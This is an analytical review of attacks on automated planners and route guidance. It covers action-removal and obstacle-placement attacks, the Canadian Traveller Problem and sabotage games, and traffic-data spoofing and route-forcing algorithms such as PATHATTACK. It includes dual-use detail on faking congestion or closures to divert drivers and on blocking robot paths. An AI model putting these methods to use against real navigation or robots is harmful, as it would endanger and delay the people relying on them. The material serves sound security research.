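Vie and colleagues don't report what happens if the attacker deletes actions at random, so a high success rate could reflect a good heuristic or a task that is easy to disrupt. In Openstacks, for example, a factory has to make every product its customers ordered. If only one action makes a given product, deleting that action leaves no plan, and an attacker who picks actions at random might delete one like it fairly often. The 100% success rate could then be due more to the domain than to the windows.

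*Occluding the Solution Space* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that places small boxes in a robot arm's workspace so that its planner can no longer find a way for the arm to reach an object. The attacker knows the shape of the arm, the scene and the goal, but never queries the planner. Before the attack, the attacker samples 15,000 collision-free arm positions and divides the space into cubes with 2 cm edges. Each position adds a weight to every cube that the arm occupies. The weight is higher if the arm can move easily from that position and has plenty of clearance, because planners tend to choose such positions.

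The result is a map of the places the arm is most likely to pass through. The attacker then places boxes with 5 cm edges one at a time, each where it covers the most weight not yet covered. The boxes must be near the direct path from the start to the goal, at least 10 cm from either end, and at least 5 cm apart. Finding the best set of positions is NP-hard, but without the spacing rule this greedy method always covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest weight that the same number of boxes could cover. The guarantee applies to the weight covered, not to the number of plans that fail.

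Tang and colleagues compared boxes placed by their new heuristic with randomly placed boxes in the same region, using 500 runs for each combination of scene, planner, method and number of boxes. The random boxes show how fragile a scene is by itself, so any difference reflects the heuristic's contribution. In the hardest case they describe, the planner PRM* still succeeded almost every time with one box placed randomly or by an older method that queries a planner repeatedly. With one box placed by the new heuristic, its success rate dropped to 71.2%. In easier scenes, a single box made little difference wherever it was.

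The planners had only five seconds and one attempt per run, so a failure doesn't prove that no path remained. The attack partly relies on this, since it is designed to force the arm into narrow passages where planning is harder. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes an attack by Vemprala and Kapoor with a similar effect on planners that use numerical optimisation. Their attack uses states that make the planner's calculations fail or take far too long.

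### A rule that needs no training

The closest recent work on planning tasks is defensive. In *Planning Task Shielding*, Pozanco, Totis and colleagues (2026) consider tasks whose goal must never be reached, such as approving an application while it is still under review for concerns about the client. They look for the fewest edits to grounded actions needed to ensure that no plan reaches the goal. An edit adds a precondition, stops the action from setting a fact to true, or makes the action set a fact to false.

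These results also apply to removal attacks. Each edit can only weaken an action, and deleting the action weakens it as much as possible. So if m edits leave no plan, deleting the edited actions also leaves no plan, and this takes at most m deletions.

One simple heuristic looks only at the goal. For each goal fact that is not yet true, it counts the grounded actions that can make it true. It then picks the fact with the fewest such actions and edits those actions so that they no longer make it true. In the air cargo task, only two actions can make "cargo 1 at JFK" true, namely unloading it there from plane 1 and from plane 2. The heuristic picks these two (or the corresponding two for cargo 2) and makes the task unsolvable with the fewest possible removals. It needs no search, training tasks or table.

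Pozanco and colleagues tested this rule and several search methods on 90 tasks, with 30 minutes for each. Forty were artificial, with a controlled number of plans, and the other fifty were the ten smallest tasks from each of five standard domains. The table shows how often each of the main methods left no plan.

| Method | Tasks made unsolvable, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Block the goal fact with the fewest actions | 90 |
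| Compute 100 plans, then find the fewest edits that block them all | 49 |
| Try edits one after another, up to 15 deep | 43 |
| Try all single edits, then all pairs, and so on | 42 |

The simple rule was also the fastest, but it often used more edits than necessary. On the artificial tasks it used 47.8% more than the minimum on average, and on some standard tasks it used up to nine extra edits. That could exceed the limit for an attacker allowed only a few edits. A better rule would also use facts that every plan must make true at some point. *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (2022) uses such facts to stop an opponent, and notes that the goals are the most obvious examples.

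In many of the standard tasks, a single well-chosen edit was enough. This makes high success rates in benchmark domains weaker evidence that a heuristic is good, because many benchmark tasks may be easy to break by looking at the goal. Vie and colleagues did not compare the window heuristic with a rule based on the goal. The cargo example suggests that the two would often choose the same actions, since the window shown there ends with the unloading that achieves the goal.

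The artificial tasks were harder to block because they had many separate routes to the goal. Even those with 16 plans needed about 11 edits, too many to find by searching every combination.

Pozanco and colleagues also tried a search that favoured edits after which the planner needed a longer plan or more time, hoping these changes would indicate that the task was close to becoming unsolvable. The search did no better than the unguided ones, either in the number of tasks it made unsolvable or in the number of edits it needed. An attacker who wants to block a task therefore can't expect to succeed by always choosing the removal that lengthens the plan most. The experiment doesn't show how well heuristics can make a plan as expensive as possible while leaving the task solvable, because none of these methods was designed to raise plan cost.

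Little further work has aimed to raise a task's least cost. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the paper by Vie and colleagues only as a preprint, and there appears to be no peer-reviewed version or independent replication of the Fast Downward experiments. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso, 2026) surveys researchers' reasons for changing a task's actions. The reasons it lists include making unsolvable tasks solvable, making a given plan optimal, revealing or hiding an agent's goal, and blocking every plan, but not raising the least cost.

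### Learned estimates on attack graphs

Heuristics for removing edges from graphs have developed further, mostly to defend corporate networks. Many organisations manage their accounts, computers and permissions with Microsoft's Active Directory. An attack graph of such a network has an edge wherever an intruder who controls one account or computer could take over another. The intruder looks for a path to the domain administrator, who controls everything, and the defender blocks edges to make that path longer or less likely to succeed.

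*Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) credits Guo and colleagues with a 2022 heuristic that uses a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring nodes. They developed it because their exact method for choosing edges did not scale well enough. In 2023 they added methods based on reinforcement learning and integer programming.

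*Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses a graph neural network to estimate how likely an intruder is to reach the administrator, given a complete set of blocked edges. The network takes as input the graph and, for each node, the chances of success along five short but different paths to the administrator. The defender can then compare many sets of blocked edges without computing the intruder's best strategy for each.

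Like the window heuristic, this method replaces a slow calculation with something learned in advance. But the network scores a whole set of removals at once, so it can in principle identify edges that are worth blocking only in combination, which a table of single removals cannot do.

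## What changes when the attacker acts while the plan is being carried out?

Suppose the agent in the air cargo task starts on the plan that uses only plane 1. It loads cargo 1 and flies to JFK, and the attacker then deletes "unload cargo 1 from plane 1 at JFK". Only plane 2 can now deliver cargo 1, and plane 1 can put the cargo down only at SFO, so both planes have to fly there for the transfer. The rest of the job takes eight steps instead of four, and the total cost is 10. If the attacker had made the same deletion before planning started, the agent would have used plane 2, and the total cost would have been 6.

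### Why waiting helps the attacker

While the agent follows a least-cost plan, the damage from a removal is the increase in the cost of finishing from the current state. Let D(s) be the least cost of reaching the goal from state s, and let D_R(s) be the same cost after the attacker removes a set of actions R. An agent that has got from s₀ to s has already spent D(s₀) − D(s), so an attack at that point raises the total by

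D_R(s) − D(s)

which in the example is 8 − 4 = 4.

The difference D_R − D never shrinks while the attacker waits, as long as the agent has not yet used a removed action. Suppose the agent's next step costs c and takes it from s to s′. D falls by exactly c, because the agent is on a least-cost plan. D_R falls by at most c, because one way to finish from s is to take that step and continue from s′. The best moment to remove an action is therefore just before the agent uses it, since removing it afterwards may have no effect.

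An online attacker can also see which plan the agent has chosen. The air cargo task has 24 least-cost plans, and an offline attacker must break all of them at once to raise the cost. An online attacker with the same budget and knowledge can still make every change before the first step, so acting online never makes the attacker worse off.

### Walls in front of a moving agent

The online attack of Vie and colleagues uses this advantage by blocking the cell that the agent is about to enter. Each time the agent moves through the maze, the attacker does the following:

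1. Predict the agent's next cell. The prediction is the neighbouring cell with the lowest heuristic distance to the goal.
2. Compare the three-by-three patch around that cell with a table of stored windows, allowing rotations.
3. If a window matches, put a wall in the predicted cell, which forces the agent to replan.
4. If nothing matches, wait for the next move.

The attack ends when the attacker runs out of walls or the agent reaches the goal. The attacker doesn't run a planner during the attack. The strongest of the three online attackers doesn't have to predict the agent's next cell because it already knows it.

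The tests used random mazes of 15 by 15 cells with a wall frequency of 0.25. The agent could move up, down, left or right and planned its route with D* Lite, guided by the straight-line distance to the goal. The attackers had built their tables from 500 random mazes, and each attacker could place one or two walls.

| Attacker | Success, 1 wall | Success, 2 walls | Average added steps, 1 wall | Average added steps, 2 walls |
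|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the heuristic and the next cell | 66.86% | 82.65% | 2.48 | 4.62 |
| Knows the heuristic | 57.53% | 79.73% | 2.27 | 4.44 |
| Black-box | 60.41% | 82.75% | 2.53 | 5.48 |

These results are easier to interpret than the Fast Downward ones because D* Lite finds shortest paths, so any added steps must come from the walls. The detours were mostly short. On a grid without diagonal moves, all routes between the same two cells have lengths that are either all even or all odd, so a successful attack adds at least two steps. If the average of 2.48 covers only the mazes where the route became longer, at least three-quarters of those detours were exactly two steps. If it also covers mazes where the wall made no difference, the average detour was at least 3.7 steps. Vie and colleagues do not say which mazes the average covers or how many mazes became unsolvable.

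The attackers in the top two rows of the table used the same 231 windows, so comparing them shows the value of knowing the agent's next move. Knowing the next cell raised the success rate by about nine percentage points with one wall and three with two walls.

The black-box attacker appears to have outperformed the one who knew the heuristic, but the comparison isn't fair because they used different tables. The black-box attacker used the Manhattan distance to predict moves and to build a separate table of only 45 windows. Vie and colleagues kept a window in this table only if it had done damage often enough in the training mazes, with a threshold of 10. They set the threshold for the larger table to zero, so it included windows that had done damage only once. An attacker with the larger table probably wastes more walls on weak matches.

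It is also uncertain whether the black-box attacker did better. Elsewhere in the paper, Vie and colleagues give its success rates as 56.52% and 78.98%, which would put it about one percentage point below the attacker who knew the heuristic. They do not say how many mazes they tested, so a difference in either direction could be due to chance.

Knowing the heuristic should not help the attacker much, because the heuristic affects at most which of several equally short paths D* Lite picks. If a wall forces the path away from the goal at first, both the straight-line and the Manhattan distance can predict the wrong cell. An attacker with a map of the maze would do better to compute the shortest paths directly.

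The larger table, with 231 windows, is hard to reconcile with the published description. A three-by-three window with an open centre has only 70 distinct arrangements of walls if rotations of the same arrangement count as one. The table must also record something else, such as the agent's direction, or count some rotations separately.

A computer can find the worst online attack on a maze of this size exactly, so a heuristic isn't needed. The maze has about 169 open cells, which gives about 14,000 ways to place up to two walls and, with the agent's position included, about 2.4 million arrangements. Vie and colleagues don't report the effect of either this attack or random wall placement, so it is unclear how much the windows contributed.

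### Roads found blocked on arrival

Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced a related problem in 1991, the Canadian Traveller Problem. The traveller has a complete map with the length of every road, but snow may have blocked up to k roads. The traveller discovers a blockage only on reaching one end of the road. Blocked roads stay blocked, and at least one route to the destination is open.

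The usual measure of a strategy is its competitive ratio, the distance the agent travels divided by the length of the shortest open route. Vie and colleagues instead compare the agent's path with the shortest path available before the attack. An attack that leaves only one long route therefore counts as a success in their tests, even if the agent takes that route from the start and has a competitive ratio of 1.

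*A Survey of Randomized Algorithms for the Canadian Traveller Problem* (Westover, Sheffield and Chang, 2022) explains the worst case with a simple map. It has k + 1 separate routes of equal length, and k of them are blocked at the far end. Suppose there are four routes of 10 km each, with three of them blocked. A deterministic traveller follows a fixed rule, so an attacker who knows the rule can predict the order in which the traveller will try the routes and leave only the last one open. The traveller makes three failed round trips of 20 km each and then a successful trip of 10 km, for a total of 70 km, which is seven times the length of the open route. With k blocked routes, the ratio is 2k + 1.

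If the traveller had known about the three blockages at the start, the blockages would have added no distance, because one 10 km route was still open. All the extra distance comes from discovering them late. The attacker therefore blocks the far end of each route, so that the traveller has to go almost the whole way before turning back.

Stephan Westphal proved in 2009 that no deterministic strategy can guarantee a ratio below 2k + 1 on every map. The traveller can achieve this ratio by always taking the shortest route not known to be blocked, and returning to the start after meeting a blockage before trying again. The best open route is available on every attempt, so the traveller never sets out on a longer one. At most k attempts fail, each adding at most twice the length of the best open route, and the final successful trip adds at most that length once.

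Finding the best strategy for a particular map can be much harder. *Canadian Traveller Problems in Temporal Graphs* (2024) describes a version by Bar-Noy and Schieber in which an adversary can block up to k roads during the trip. Deciding how well the traveller can do is PSPACE-complete if k is part of the input, but takes polynomial time for any fixed k.

### Replanning from the current position

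D* Lite replans from its current position, which researchers on the Canadian Traveller Problem call the greedy strategy. This avoids needless backtracking, but its worst-case competitive ratio is far higher than 2k + 1. Chernyshev, Marin and Pyrko (2026), in *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids*, credit Xu and colleagues with showing that the ratio can grow exponentially with k.

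For example, suppose an open road of 10 km leads to the destination. A second road from the start passes three junctions, which lie just under 10, 30 and 70 km from the start. Each junction has a very short link to the destination, but all three links are blocked. The greedy traveller drives to the nearest junction and finds its link blocked. Going back and taking the open road would take 20 km, but the next junction is slightly less than 20 km ahead, so the traveller drives on. At the second junction, going back would take 40 km and the third junction is slightly less than 40 km ahead, so the traveller drives on again. After finding the third link blocked, the traveller has to drive 70 km back and take the open road. The total is about 150 km, compared with 30 km for a traveller who turned back after the first blockage.

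City streets and mazes don't usually have distances that double in this way. On a rectangular grid of equal roads, Xu and colleagues proved that the greedy strategy travels at most three times the best distance, provided k is not too large compared with the distance from start to destination. Chernyshev and colleagues show that this bound fails with more blockages. In their example, the destination is three steps to the right of the start. After one step, the traveller finds the roads ahead and downwards blocked, so goes up a row. The next road across is blocked too, and going up another row again looks like the shortest detour. With ten blockages, the traveller takes 21 steps, although a route one row below the start takes only five. With k blockages, the traveller goes (2k + 1)/5 times the best distance.

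Chernyshev and colleagues also give a better strategy for such grids, in which the traveller searches within a limited distance and doubles the limit if the search fails, instead of continuing in the same direction. The ratio then grows no faster than a constant times √k, and no deterministic strategy can improve on that rate. The guarantee requires roads of equal length and no holes larger than a single square. With larger holes, an attacker can again force a ratio of at least 2k − 1. The mazes in the D* Lite tests usually have such holes, because each wall fills a whole cell, so the √k guarantee does not cover them.

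### An opponent who moves after every step

Johan van Benthem proposed the sabotage game, in which an opponent responds to every move. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (Gierasimczuk and Thoft, 2026) describes the classic version. A runner moves along one edge of a graph, then a demon deletes any edge in the graph, and they take turns until the runner either reaches the goal and wins or gets stuck and loses. The runner can see every deletion. The demon has no overall budget, and the length of the runner's route doesn't matter.

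Working backwards from the end of the game shows who wins. The runner can win within n + 1 moves if she is already at the goal, or if she has a move after which she can still win within n moves whichever edge the demon deletes. Each extra step in her route gives the demon another deletion, so she needs more spare edges to reach a distant goal.

In a version of the game where the demon deletes grounded actions instead of edges, the demon wins the air cargo task in two turns. Delivering cargo 1 takes the agent at least three steps. The demon deletes "unload cargo 1 from plane 1 at JFK" after the agent's first step and "unload cargo 1 from plane 2 at JFK" after the second, which leaves no way to deliver cargo 1.

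Löding and Rohde (2003), in *Solving the Sabotage Game Is PSPACE-Hard*, proved that deciding whether the runner can win is PSPACE-hard. The game lasts at most as many rounds as there are edges, so the problem is also in PSPACE and therefore PSPACE-complete, even though finding a route on a fixed road map is easy. Deciding whether k offline removals can lengthen the shortest path to a given level is only NP-complete, because a proposed set of removals is easy to check. A demon's strategy, by contrast, needs a response to every move the runner might make, which is usually far too much to write down and check.

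Real attackers seldom take turns with their victims. Gierasimczuk and Thoft also define a version in which both players choose an edge at the same time. If they choose the same edge, nothing changes, so a game can go on forever.

Raju, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2023) argue in *On the complexity of sabotage games for network security* that the classic game gives the saboteur too much freedom. In their version, the saboteur also moves through the network and can disable only the nodes at either end of the edge she has just crossed. The difficulty of finding a winning strategy for the traveller depends on whether the saboteur has a budget and whether the traveller can see everything she does.

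| Saboteur's budget | Disabled nodes the traveller can see | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | All, none or only adjacent ones | PSPACE-complete |
| Fixed | All | Polynomial time |
| Fixed | None | PSPACE-complete |
| Fixed | Only adjacent ones | EXPTIME-complete |

EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, and no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them. The game is easiest to solve when the budget is fixed and the traveller sees everything, because the players' positions and the disabled nodes then describe the whole situation. In a network of n nodes with a budget of m, there are at most about n^(m+2) situations, and a computer can solve the game by working backwards through them. This quickly becomes impractical as m grows.

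Who wins can also depend on whether the damage is visible. In one of Raju and colleagues' examples, an intruder can disable one router on the way to a company's network. A message can always get through if the sender can see which router is down or if each router can detect a disabled neighbour. If neither is possible, no strategy guarantees delivery.

### Fixed blockages, pursuers and random routes

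Parking vans across several streets overnight is close to the Canadian Traveller Problem, because the blockages are in place before the trip starts and a driver without traffic reports finds them on arrival. Following a delivery robot with a few boxes is closer to the online attack of Vie and colleagues, because the attacker can place only a few obstacles but can choose each location at the last moment. The sabotage game better describes an intruder who can shut down any link in a computer network while the routers exchange updates about which links are down. If the intruder has to break into one machine before reaching the next, the version by Raju and colleagues fits better.

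Against a deterministic traveller, blockages made in advance can do as much harm as those made by a follower, because an attacker who knows the traveller's rule can predict every move. Choosing routes at random removes this advantage. If the traveller tries the four 10 km routes in random order, each blocked route is equally likely to come before or after the open one, so the traveller makes 1.5 failed trips on average. The expected distance is 1.5 × 20 + 10 = 40 km instead of 70 km. In general, the expected ratio falls from 2k + 1 to k + 1, and Westphal proved that no random strategy can guarantee a lower one.

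This gain depends on the attacker choosing the blockages without knowing the traveller's random choices. Theorists call such an attacker an oblivious adversary. An attacker who follows the traveller can wait until the traveller is almost at the end of a route, block it, and do the same on the next two. The traveller then drives 70 km no matter how they randomize their choices.

Unpredictable moves could still help against an attacker who has to guess the next step. In the mazes, the attacker who had to guess succeeded in 57.53% of cases with one wall, compared with 66.86% for the attacker who knew the next cell. The difference gives a rough idea of the possible benefit, although a robot that moves more randomly may also take longer paths.

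Random choices also have a cost when nobody attacks. Suppose there are two separate routes, of 10 and 20 km, and at most one is blocked. Using the formula that Westover and colleagues derive, the traveller should try the shorter route first with a probability of

20² / (10² + 20²) = 0.8

The expected distance is then 1.8 times the best possible, whichever route is blocked. A traveller who always tries the shorter route first drives twice the best possible distance in the worst case. But if neither route is blocked, the random traveller drives 12 km on average instead of 10.

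Bender (2015), in *An optimal randomized online algorithm for the k-Canadian Traveller Problem*, gives a strategy that achieves k + 1 on any map where the routes share no junctions except the start and the destination. (Westover and colleagues explain that the original method could fail for some combinations of route lengths, and that Shiri and Salman corrected it.) Most real routes overlap, so a single blockage can close many of them. For general maps, Demaine, Huang and colleagues, in *Canadians Should Travel Randomly*, achieve an expected ratio of

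(1 + √2/2)k + 1

or about 1.71k + 1. With three blockages, that is 6.1 instead of 7. Their traveller returns to the start after each failure and chooses randomly among the routes that are nearly as short as the best one.

How the traveller randomises also matters. *The Covering Canadian Traveller Problem Revisited* (2023) cites a proof by Bergé and colleagues that memoryless random strategies cannot achieve a ratio better than 2k plus a constant. For large k, this is hardly better than following a fixed rule.

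## How could false messages and records reach a planner?

In the experiments so far, the attackers changed the planning task directly, by deleting grounded actions or placing walls. Outside an experiment, an attacker has to work through the sources that supply the planner's input. A car's route planner takes data from mapping companies, road authorities, roadside sensors, other vehicles and strangers' phones. Different people control each source, and each source affects a different part of the planning task.

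| Data | Who could falsify it | Part of the task it changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic speeds | Anyone whose phone reports to the navigation service, or who controls a road sensor | Action costs | Shown in the field |
| Road closures on a map | Anyone who can edit the map or report a closure | Available actions | Calculated on real road maps |
| Demand for travel | Anyone who can create fake users | Predicted action costs | Mathematical models |
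| Messages between vehicles | The owner or hijacker of a vehicle | Available manoeuvres, action costs | Argued, with simulated messages |
| Vehicle counts at traffic lights | Anyone who can simulate the signals of extra vehicles | The traffic lights' initial state | Simulation |
| Airport ground traffic | Anyone who controls the planner's input | Available actions | Benchmark tasks |
| Stock and equipment in a chemical plant | Anyone who breaks into the plant's database | Initial state | Argued only |
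| Load in a data centre | Anyone who runs a program there | Initial state | Argued only |

### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

Navigation services use the phones of people in traffic to estimate how fast it is moving. The German artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart with 99 smartphones through the streets of Berlin in a performance that made the news in February 2020. According to the Japan Media Arts Festival's page on *Google Maps Hacks*, the phones were second-hand and could turn a street on Google Maps from green (no congestion) to red. Android Authority adds that each phone had its own Google account and SIM card. Other people later repeated the trick, in one case with only 20 phones.

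Vie and colleagues cite Weckert's performance as an example of an attack on route planning, and report that mapping software directed people nearby away from an otherwise empty street. Weckert needed no access to Google's computers. His phones sent true positions, and the service wrongly counted 99 slow phones as 99 slow cars. The performance was an artwork, so it provides no measurement of how many drivers changed their route or how much time they lost.

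False congestion raises the cost of an action without removing it, which limits the harm to a single driver. Let w(r) be the true travel time of a route r, and F(r) the false delay that the attacker has added to it. If r is the driver's best route but the navigation service recommends r′, then r′ must appear to be at least as fast:

w(r′) + F(r′) ≤ w(r) + F(r)

Since F(r′) cannot be negative, w(r′) − w(r) is at most F(r). A false ten-minute jam can therefore delay the driver by at most ten minutes, and by less if there is a good alternative. If the false delay is too small to change the route, the planner reports a higher plan cost but the driver loses no time. A false road closure has no such limit, because it works like an infinite delay.

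An attacker can also make a slow route look fast. *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (2026) models an attack that lowers the travel time displayed for every route through certain roads. If the true time is c, the display shows

(1 − γ)c

where γ, the intensity of the attack, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a driver's best route takes 20 minutes and avoids the targeted roads, while another takes 36 minutes and uses one of them. With γ = 0.5, the second route appears to take 18 minutes, so the driver chooses it. The plan cost has fallen from 20 to 18, but the trip takes 16 minutes longer. Anyone who looked for attacks by watching for a rise in plan cost would miss this one.

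The attacker in that model targets the roads that lie on the most shortest paths, which anyone can work out from a public map. The model also covers many drivers over many days, and their trust in the guidance depends on how wrong it has been. The number of drivers matters because the ten-minute limit assumes that true travel times stay the same. A false report that sends thousands of cars down the same side street slows it for everyone, including drivers who ignored the report. The study describes its attack as a stylised upper bound, and it does not model how someone would break into a navigation service or what defences the service might have.

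*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) warns that false data could divert enough vehicles to cause widespread gridlock. It adds that an attacker could tamper with roadside sensors instead of phones, because many transport systems are poorly secured. Weckert's performance does not show that an attack on this scale is feasible, since one cart can slow only one street at a time.

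*Automated Road Traffic Congestion Detection and Alarm Systems* (2016) distinguishes local attacks, in which the attacker must be near the road or its equipment, from remote ones. Local attacks usually cost more and are easier to detect. Weckert's attack was local, because he had to walk down the street with his cart. Someone who could fake the phones in software could target streets all over a city remotely.

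### Fake travellers

In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many users or devices. Besides faking slow traffic, the attacker can fake high demand for travel between two places. A navigation service that spreads its users across several routes to prevent jams may then keep real drivers off a road to leave room for the fake ones.

*Securing Intelligent Transportation Systems Against Spoofing Attacks* (2021) studies a version of this mathematically. An operator divides traffic among the routes through a network of queues, based on demand and how fast each queue moves. The attacker adds phantom demand, which does harm only because the operator then divides real traffic according to the wrong totals.

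*PRADA* (2024) models an attacker who wants to steer drivers towards a particular road to benefit some group. The attacker and the navigation service play a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker falsifies the demand between chosen places. These attacks can sometimes improve traffic overall, so a successful attack does not necessarily make journeys longer.

Fake vehicles can also affect drivers who never use a navigation service. Adaptive traffic lights set their green phases according to the vehicles they detect, so they may give green time to fake vehicles while real ones wait. The false data then causes real congestion, which a navigation service would report correctly. *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems* (2020) tests a coordinated Sybil attack on traffic lights in a simulation of about 4 km² of downtown Montréal. The simulation uses the city's signal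 timings for 8 to 9 a.m. and travel data from a 2013 survey, but leaves out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and lorries.

### Messages between vehicles

Connected vehicles can send each other their position and movement, and warn of hazards. Vie and colleagues point out that a vehicle's owner could send false messages for selfish reasons, such as clearing the road ahead. A false warning of an obstacle in the left lane would keep the cars behind from planning to move into that lane, at least until their own sensors showed that it was clear. A false warning about a distant road would instead affect the route planner, and the car's sensors could not check it until the car got there.

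Vie and colleagues argue this case without testing it. *Evaluating the impact of adversarial traffic patterns on vanet communication* (August 2026) comes closer to a test, but does not show false messages changing any vehicle's route. In its simulation, a third of the vehicles send false road identifiers, false emergency messages and false congestion warnings. Normal vehicles ignore messages with the false identifiers, so the simulation can show how such messages load the radio network, but not what would happen if a planner acted on them.

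In another attack in the same study, called a "congestion attack", half the vehicles transmit at the same moments to overload the radio channel. The attack doesn't create a false traffic jam, but it could still harm a route planner by keeping true warnings from getting through, so that drivers discover a blocked road only when they reach it. They would then be in the position of the Canadian traveller, whose extra distance comes mostly from discovering blocked roads late.

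### Forcing a chosen route

An attacker such as the owner of a toll road may want to steer traffic onto a particular route instead of delaying it. Miller, Shafi and colleagues (2021), in *PATHATTACK*, call this problem Force Path Cut. The attacker chooses a target route p* from a start s to a destination t, then removes the set of roads with the lowest total removal cost that leaves p* shorter than every other remaining route.

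Let P be the set of all other routes from s to t that are no longer than p*. If c_e is the cost of removing road e, and x_e is 1 if the attacker removes it and 0 otherwise, the problem is

minimise Σ c_e x_e
subject to Σ x_e ≥ 1 over the roads of each route in P,
x_e = 0 for every road e on p*

This is the weighted set cover problem. Each road "covers" the routes that use it, and the attacker must cover every route in P at the lowest total weight.

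Suppose four routes lead to a stadium. Two take 10 and 11 minutes and start on different streets but cross the same bridge. A third takes 12 minutes through a tunnel, and the fourth, a toll road, takes 15. An attacker needs to close only the bridge and the tunnel to make the planner choose the toll road. An attacker who could close three roads and wanted to do the most damage would also close the toll road, leaving no way to the stadium.

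Cutting off part of the network never helps an attacker who wants to force a route. If the removals split the network in two, s and t are still in the same part, because the forced route p* connects them. The attacker could then reopen one road between the two parts without creating a new route from s to t, and would have one fewer road to close. Miller, Shafi and colleagues (2023), in *Defense Against Shortest Path Attacks*, state that an optimal attack of this kind never disconnects the network. They also propose a defence that publishes slightly altered road lengths.

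A large map has too many routes to list in full, so the PATHATTACK algorithm lists them one at a time, as the decomposition method for interdiction does. It stops when every open route other than p* is longer than p*.

In the stadium example, the algorithm might begin by closing a side street on the 10-minute route. The path-finder then returns the 11-minute route, and the algorithm can close the bridge instead, which blocks both routes. In 99% of the experiments, the length of the list never exceeded 5% of the number of edges in the network.

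The algorithm can choose removals greedily, always taking the road that breaks the most remaining routes per unit of cost. It can also solve a linear program in which x_e may be any fraction from 0 to 1, then use each fraction as the probability that a random draw for that road succeeds. With n routes on the list, it draws about ln(4n) times for each road and removes the road if any draw succeeds. If the removals leave a route open or cost too much, it draws again, needing fewer than two attempts on average.

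If every x_e in the linear program's solution is already 0 or 1, the attack must be optimal, because allowing fractions can only lower the minimum cost. This happened in over 98% of more than 20,000 experiments. In the extended study, *Attacking Shortest Paths by Cutting Edges*, the figure was over 86%. That study tested a different mix of networks, including directed ones, which may explain part of the gap.

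The road maps in these experiments covered Pennsylvania and the north-eastern United States. The start was a random junction, the destination was 50 road segments away, and the target was the 100th, 200th, 400th or 800th shortest route between them. Removing a road cost as much as its length. (The Pennsylvania map has no lengths, so the researchers assigned artificial ones.)

On both maps, a much simpler method did almost as well as PATHATTACK. It finds the current shortest route, removes the lowest-cost road that is not on the target route, and repeats. PATHATTACK lowered the cost only slightly and took about ten times as long. It reduced the cost far more on some other kinds of network, such as randomly weighted networks with a few highly connected hubs. Miller and colleagues suggest that on a road map many of the shortest routes between distant places may share a few short roads, which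 the simple method finds early.

These results are about which roads to close, not how to close them. The attacker sees the whole map, and the experiments delete the chosen roads. A barrier across a road or a false closure in the map data would have the same effect on a route planner.

The owner of a toll bridge has a slightly different problem, because any route will do as long as it crosses the bridge. Running PATHATTACK with the shortest existing route over the bridge as the target can close many more roads than necessary. Suppose that route shares one road with dozens of competing routes, and closing this road would make another route over the bridge the shortest overall. PATHATTACK must keep the road open because it belongs to the target, so it has to block the competing routes individually.

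*Attacking Shortest Paths by Cutting Edges* compares this approach with a better heuristic and with a slow search that could run for up to 24 hours. When the target was a single node, all three usually found attacks of the same cost. One exception was the Pennsylvania roads, where the slow search found considerably lower-cost attacks, mostly when all roads had equal length. On the north-eastern map, which has real lengths, the costs matched in a large majority of cases.

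### Forcing a route with false delays

An attacker who can fake traffic jams but not closures can still force a route. In their work on edge weights, Miller and colleagues let the attacker lengthen roads, with a budget for the total increase. The problem is then much easier than choosing closures, because a delay can be of any size. The attacker has to solve only a linear program, with no need for yes-or-no choices:

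minimise Σ d_e
subject to w(p) + Σ d_e ≥ w(p*) + δ for every other route p, where the sum runs over the roads of p,
d_e ≥ 0 for every road, and d_e = 0 on p*

Here d_e is the delay added to road e, and δ is the margin by which the target route must be faster than every other route. The PATHPERTURB algorithm adds routes to the program one at a time, and an attacker can get as close as desired to the minimum in polynomial time.

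In the stadium example, the attacker can add 5 minutes of false delay to the bridge and 3 to the tunnel, plus a little more to break ties. These 8 minutes send drivers onto the toll road, where they lose 5 real minutes. A greedy attacker who delays the first street of each competing route needs 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 minutes, because the two routes over the bridge start on different streets.

In most tests, PATHPERTURB lowered the total delay by a quarter to more than half compared with this greedy method. Unlike in the closure tests, the reductions on road maps were among the largest, but the algorithm again typically took about ten times as long.

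Adding up minutes is a questionable measure of an attacker's effort. Weckert needed one cart for one street, and a longer apparent delay might not have taken more phones. If changing a road takes a fixed amount of effort, however large the change, the problem becomes NP-hard again, according to earlier work cited in *Attacking Shortest Paths by Cutting Edges*, though that version also lets the attacker shorten roads. How easily an attacker could plan a campaign of false jams therefore depends on how much effort each jam takes, which nobody appears to have measured.

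Both kinds of attack assume that drivers take the shortest available route. La Fontaine, Muralidhar and colleagues argue in *Alternative Route-Based Attacks in Metropolitan Traffic Systems* that live navigation is making this assumption more accurate, because drivers who follow an app are more predictable than those who follow habit. The researchers expect autonomous vehicles to be even more predictable.

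### Airports, chemical plants and data centres

Vie and colleagues suggest that the same weakness exists wherever a planner relies on records that someone else can change. They offer much less evidence for systems other than road vehicles, and none of the three cases below is an observed attack.

The researchers describe their airport experiment as a simulation of a realistic attack on the planning systems of Munich Airport. The tasks, in which planes have to reach a gate or a runway, come from a planning competition whose organisers generated them with a realistic simulator of airport ground traffic. Removing two actions was enough to leave every task without a plan, but the researchers removed them inside Fast Downward. They did not test the airport's own software or any way of getting false data into it, and they note that a real attacker would have to prevent those actions in practice.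 An attacker might do this with a false record that a stretch of taxiway is closed. Controllers who can see the taxiway might correct such a record quickly, but the benchmark does not include them.

Vie and colleagues cite a 2019 newspaper report about a fault in a flight-planning program that delayed several American airlines. The report supports their point that planning failures in aviation can be serious, but an attack did not cause the fault.

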